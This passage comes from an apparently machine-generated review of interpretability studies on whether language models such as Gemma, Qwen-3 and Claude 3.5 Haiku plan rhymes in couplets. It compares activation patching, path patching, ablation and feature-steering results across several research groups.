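Ma and Rui next looked for the attention heads that carry information about the rhyme to the line break in Gemma-3-27B. They ranked the heads in layers 27 to 45 by how strongly each attends from the line break to the rhyme word. Three heads gave that word at least 95% of their attention.

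The researchers then replaced the outputs of the top-ranked heads at the line break with those from the other prompt. Patching one, two or three heads produced almost no new rhymes, but patching five produced them in 46% of samples, which is 73% of the rate from patching the whole state.

A stricter version, two-stage path patching, isolates the route from the rhyme word through the heads:

1. Run the original prompt with only the rhyme word's state replaced, and record what each head writes at the line break.
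2. Run the original prompt again, unaltered except that the chosen heads write the recorded outputs.

With five heads, this gave the new rhyme in 57% of samples, about 90% of the whole-state rate of 63%. The 90% is imprecise because the interval around it extends past 100%. Random sets of heads had no effect.

The jump between three heads and five could come from redundancy, as in the max function, or from heads whose effects add up. Additive effects could produce the jump because Ma and Rui counted finished rhymes, and a head can make the new rhyme much more likely without making it likely enough to appear.

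Suppose the log odds of the new rhyme start at −10. In one imaginary network, patching each of five heads adds 2. In another, the log odds don't change until all five are patched.

| Heads patched | Log odds, additive heads | New rhyme appears | Log odds, redundant heads | New rhyme appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −8 | 0.03% | −10 | Under 0.01% |
| 3 | −4 | 1.8% | −10 | Under 0.01% |
| 4 | −2 | 11.9% | −10 | Under 0.01% |
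| 5 | 0 | 50% | 0 | 50% |

With 100 samples, an experimenter could hardly tell the networks apart at one or three heads. The jump is therefore not evidence of redundancy until someone rules out the output threshold as its cause.

Measurements by Maar and colleagues show that such a threshold can matter. They patched two heads in Gemma2 9B that carry the rhyme from the end of the first line to later words, and measured the logit difference between the steered and unsteered continuations. Across four couplets, the two heads reproduced 59% to 93% of the effect of steering. In one couplet the difference rose from −4.94 to −1.07, 66% of the effect, but the original continuation still had the higher logit. Counting changed words would have classed that patch as a failure. These heads belong to another model and have a different function, so the example shows only that the threshold explanation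 is plausible.

To separate the explanations, an experimenter could fix the second line up to its last word and measure the total probability of words with each rhyme. Five heads have only 32 subsets, so it would be easy to patch every subset. If the heads' effects are additive, patching each head will shift the log odds by its own amount, and the shifts will sum to the joint effect. If the heads are redundant, patching a small subset will barely change even the log odds. It would also help to start with all five heads patched and restore any one of them. This would lower the log odds from 0 to −2 in the additive network, but to −10 in the redundant one.

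Testing every subset would also check a simpler possibility, that the fourth and fifth heads produce most of the effect as a pair. Ma and Rui couldn't rule this out because they added heads in order of attention. They found no measurable effect from any single head, but that test didn't cover the pair.

Neither explanation accounts for the decline with larger sets of heads. Under path patching, the rate fell to 47% with ten heads and 32% with fifteen. Some of the extra heads may suppress the new rhyme, as the copy-suppression head in GPT-2 suppresses a repeated name. Or five prompt pairs may be too few to measure the decline reliably.

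### Two sources for one rhyme

Maar and colleagues also studied Gemma3 27B. In their ablation, they stopped later words from attending to the rhyme word, the line break, or both. Blocking both ruined the rhyme, but the model still planned and rhymed well when they blocked only one. This complicates the idea of a handoff, because the line break isn't necessary even in the model where patching it works best.

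The two results are compatible. Patching puts a false rhyme at the line break while the true one remains at the rhyme word, and the model's output usually follows the false one. Blocking the line break leaves only the true rhyme, which the model can still get from the rhyme word. The softmax compensation that Edin and colleagues described may help shift attention to the rhyme word, because in Gemma2 9B the two heads that carry the rhyme attend to both positions.

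When the two groups tested the same position, they largely agreed. Ma and Rui repeated their experiment with steering vectors and again found an effect at the line break in Gemma-3-27B but not in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B. Steering produced the new rhyme in 85% to 95% of samples, more than whole-state patching had, although the prompts were different. Ma and Rui did not test Gemma2 9B, the other model that Maar and colleagues could steer at the line break. The papers' main claims differ mostly because Maar and colleagues count control through the rhyme word as planning, while Ma and Rui limit their claim to the line break.

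### Smaller models improvise the rhyme

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), Nainani, Watts and colleagues gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, which continued with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". The features promoting "habit" affected the output only at the final step, so they classify the line as improvised. The same model did plan in some programming tasks. In one, it wrote a comma inside a sorting command in preparation for the number 1, which specifies the column to sort by. When the researchers suppressed an early feature for "1", the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma.

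Jacopin tested the line break in a Gemma 2 model of the same size, using 1,260 sampled lines. Each patch copied the whole state, at every layer, from a poem that differed only in the last word before the break. The new rhyme appeared in 11 lines, compared with 4 without the patch. The model matched the original rhyme in fewer than a third of its lines, so even a patch that always redirected the rhyme would have changed only a few hundred, but that is still far more than 11. The two poems' states at the line break differed, so they contained information about the rhyme word, but the model made no detectable use of it for the rhyme.

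However, when Jacopin injected a feature for a word such as "around" at the line break, that word opened the next line in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme at the end of the line didn't change to match. Jacopin also found that even random directions had the most influence when added at the token just before the output. A search over positions can therefore find its largest effect there for reasons unrelated to planning. That can't explain the result in Haiku, where steering worked several words before the rhyme and had no effect just before it.

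### The rhyme arrives near the end of the line

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used transcoders on Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They count an internal representation as a plan only if it causes both a later word (forward planning) and earlier words that suit the later one (backward planning).

The largest model met both conditions over short distances. After "Someone who handles financial records is", features for "accountant" made it write "an" instead of "a". Setting those features to zero made "an" less likely, and boosting them in middle-sized models corrected many wrong choices between "a" and "an".

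In couplets, by contrast, the models began the second line with little preparation for the rhyme. Near the end of that line, features that detect an approaching line ending directed attention back to the first line and brought the rhyme sound forward. When Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the original rhyme features at the end of the first line and injected those for another sound, the larger models produced the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%. But the words the models wrote before the rhyme under steering made the new rhyme no more likely than the original words did. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that these models plan forwards in couplets and show little sign of planning backwards.

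Maar and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about backward planning in the same model family, probably because they used a more sensitive test. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and the steering in place, so the model could produce the new rhyme whatever words came before it. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so the model could infer the rhyme only from the preceding words. Both results could be right if those words make the rhyme slightly more likely but the model can produce it without that effect.

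Ma and Rui found no control through the line break in any Qwen3 model. This is compatible with Hanna and Ameisen's steering results if the features Hanna and Ameisen changed act through the rhyme word. The findings would also be compatible if injecting those features at seven times their normal strength had an effect that an ordinary state does not.

### What each group counts as planning

| Study | Evidence required | Result for couplets |
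|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Features for a future word are active before the line and shape it | Found in about half of the poems in Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Maar and colleagues | Steering changes the rhyme, and the earlier words make it more likely | Found in all 23 models |
| Ma and Rui | Replacing the state at a given place redirects the rhyme | At the line break, only in Gemma-3-27B |
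| Hanna and Ameisen | A representation causes the later word and earlier words that suit it | The first part in larger Qwen-3 models, little of the second |
| Nainani and colleagues | Suppressing a feature for a future word removes it and changes the words before it | Not found in Gemma-2-2B |

These tests could give different results for the same model. A model might attend to the earlier rhyme word before writing each new word, and slightly favour words that often lead to that sound. Steering the rhyme word would change both the ending and the words before it, so Maar and colleagues would find planning. Patching the line break would have no effect, and Nainani and colleagues would also find no plan, because the model never represents a particular final word in advance.
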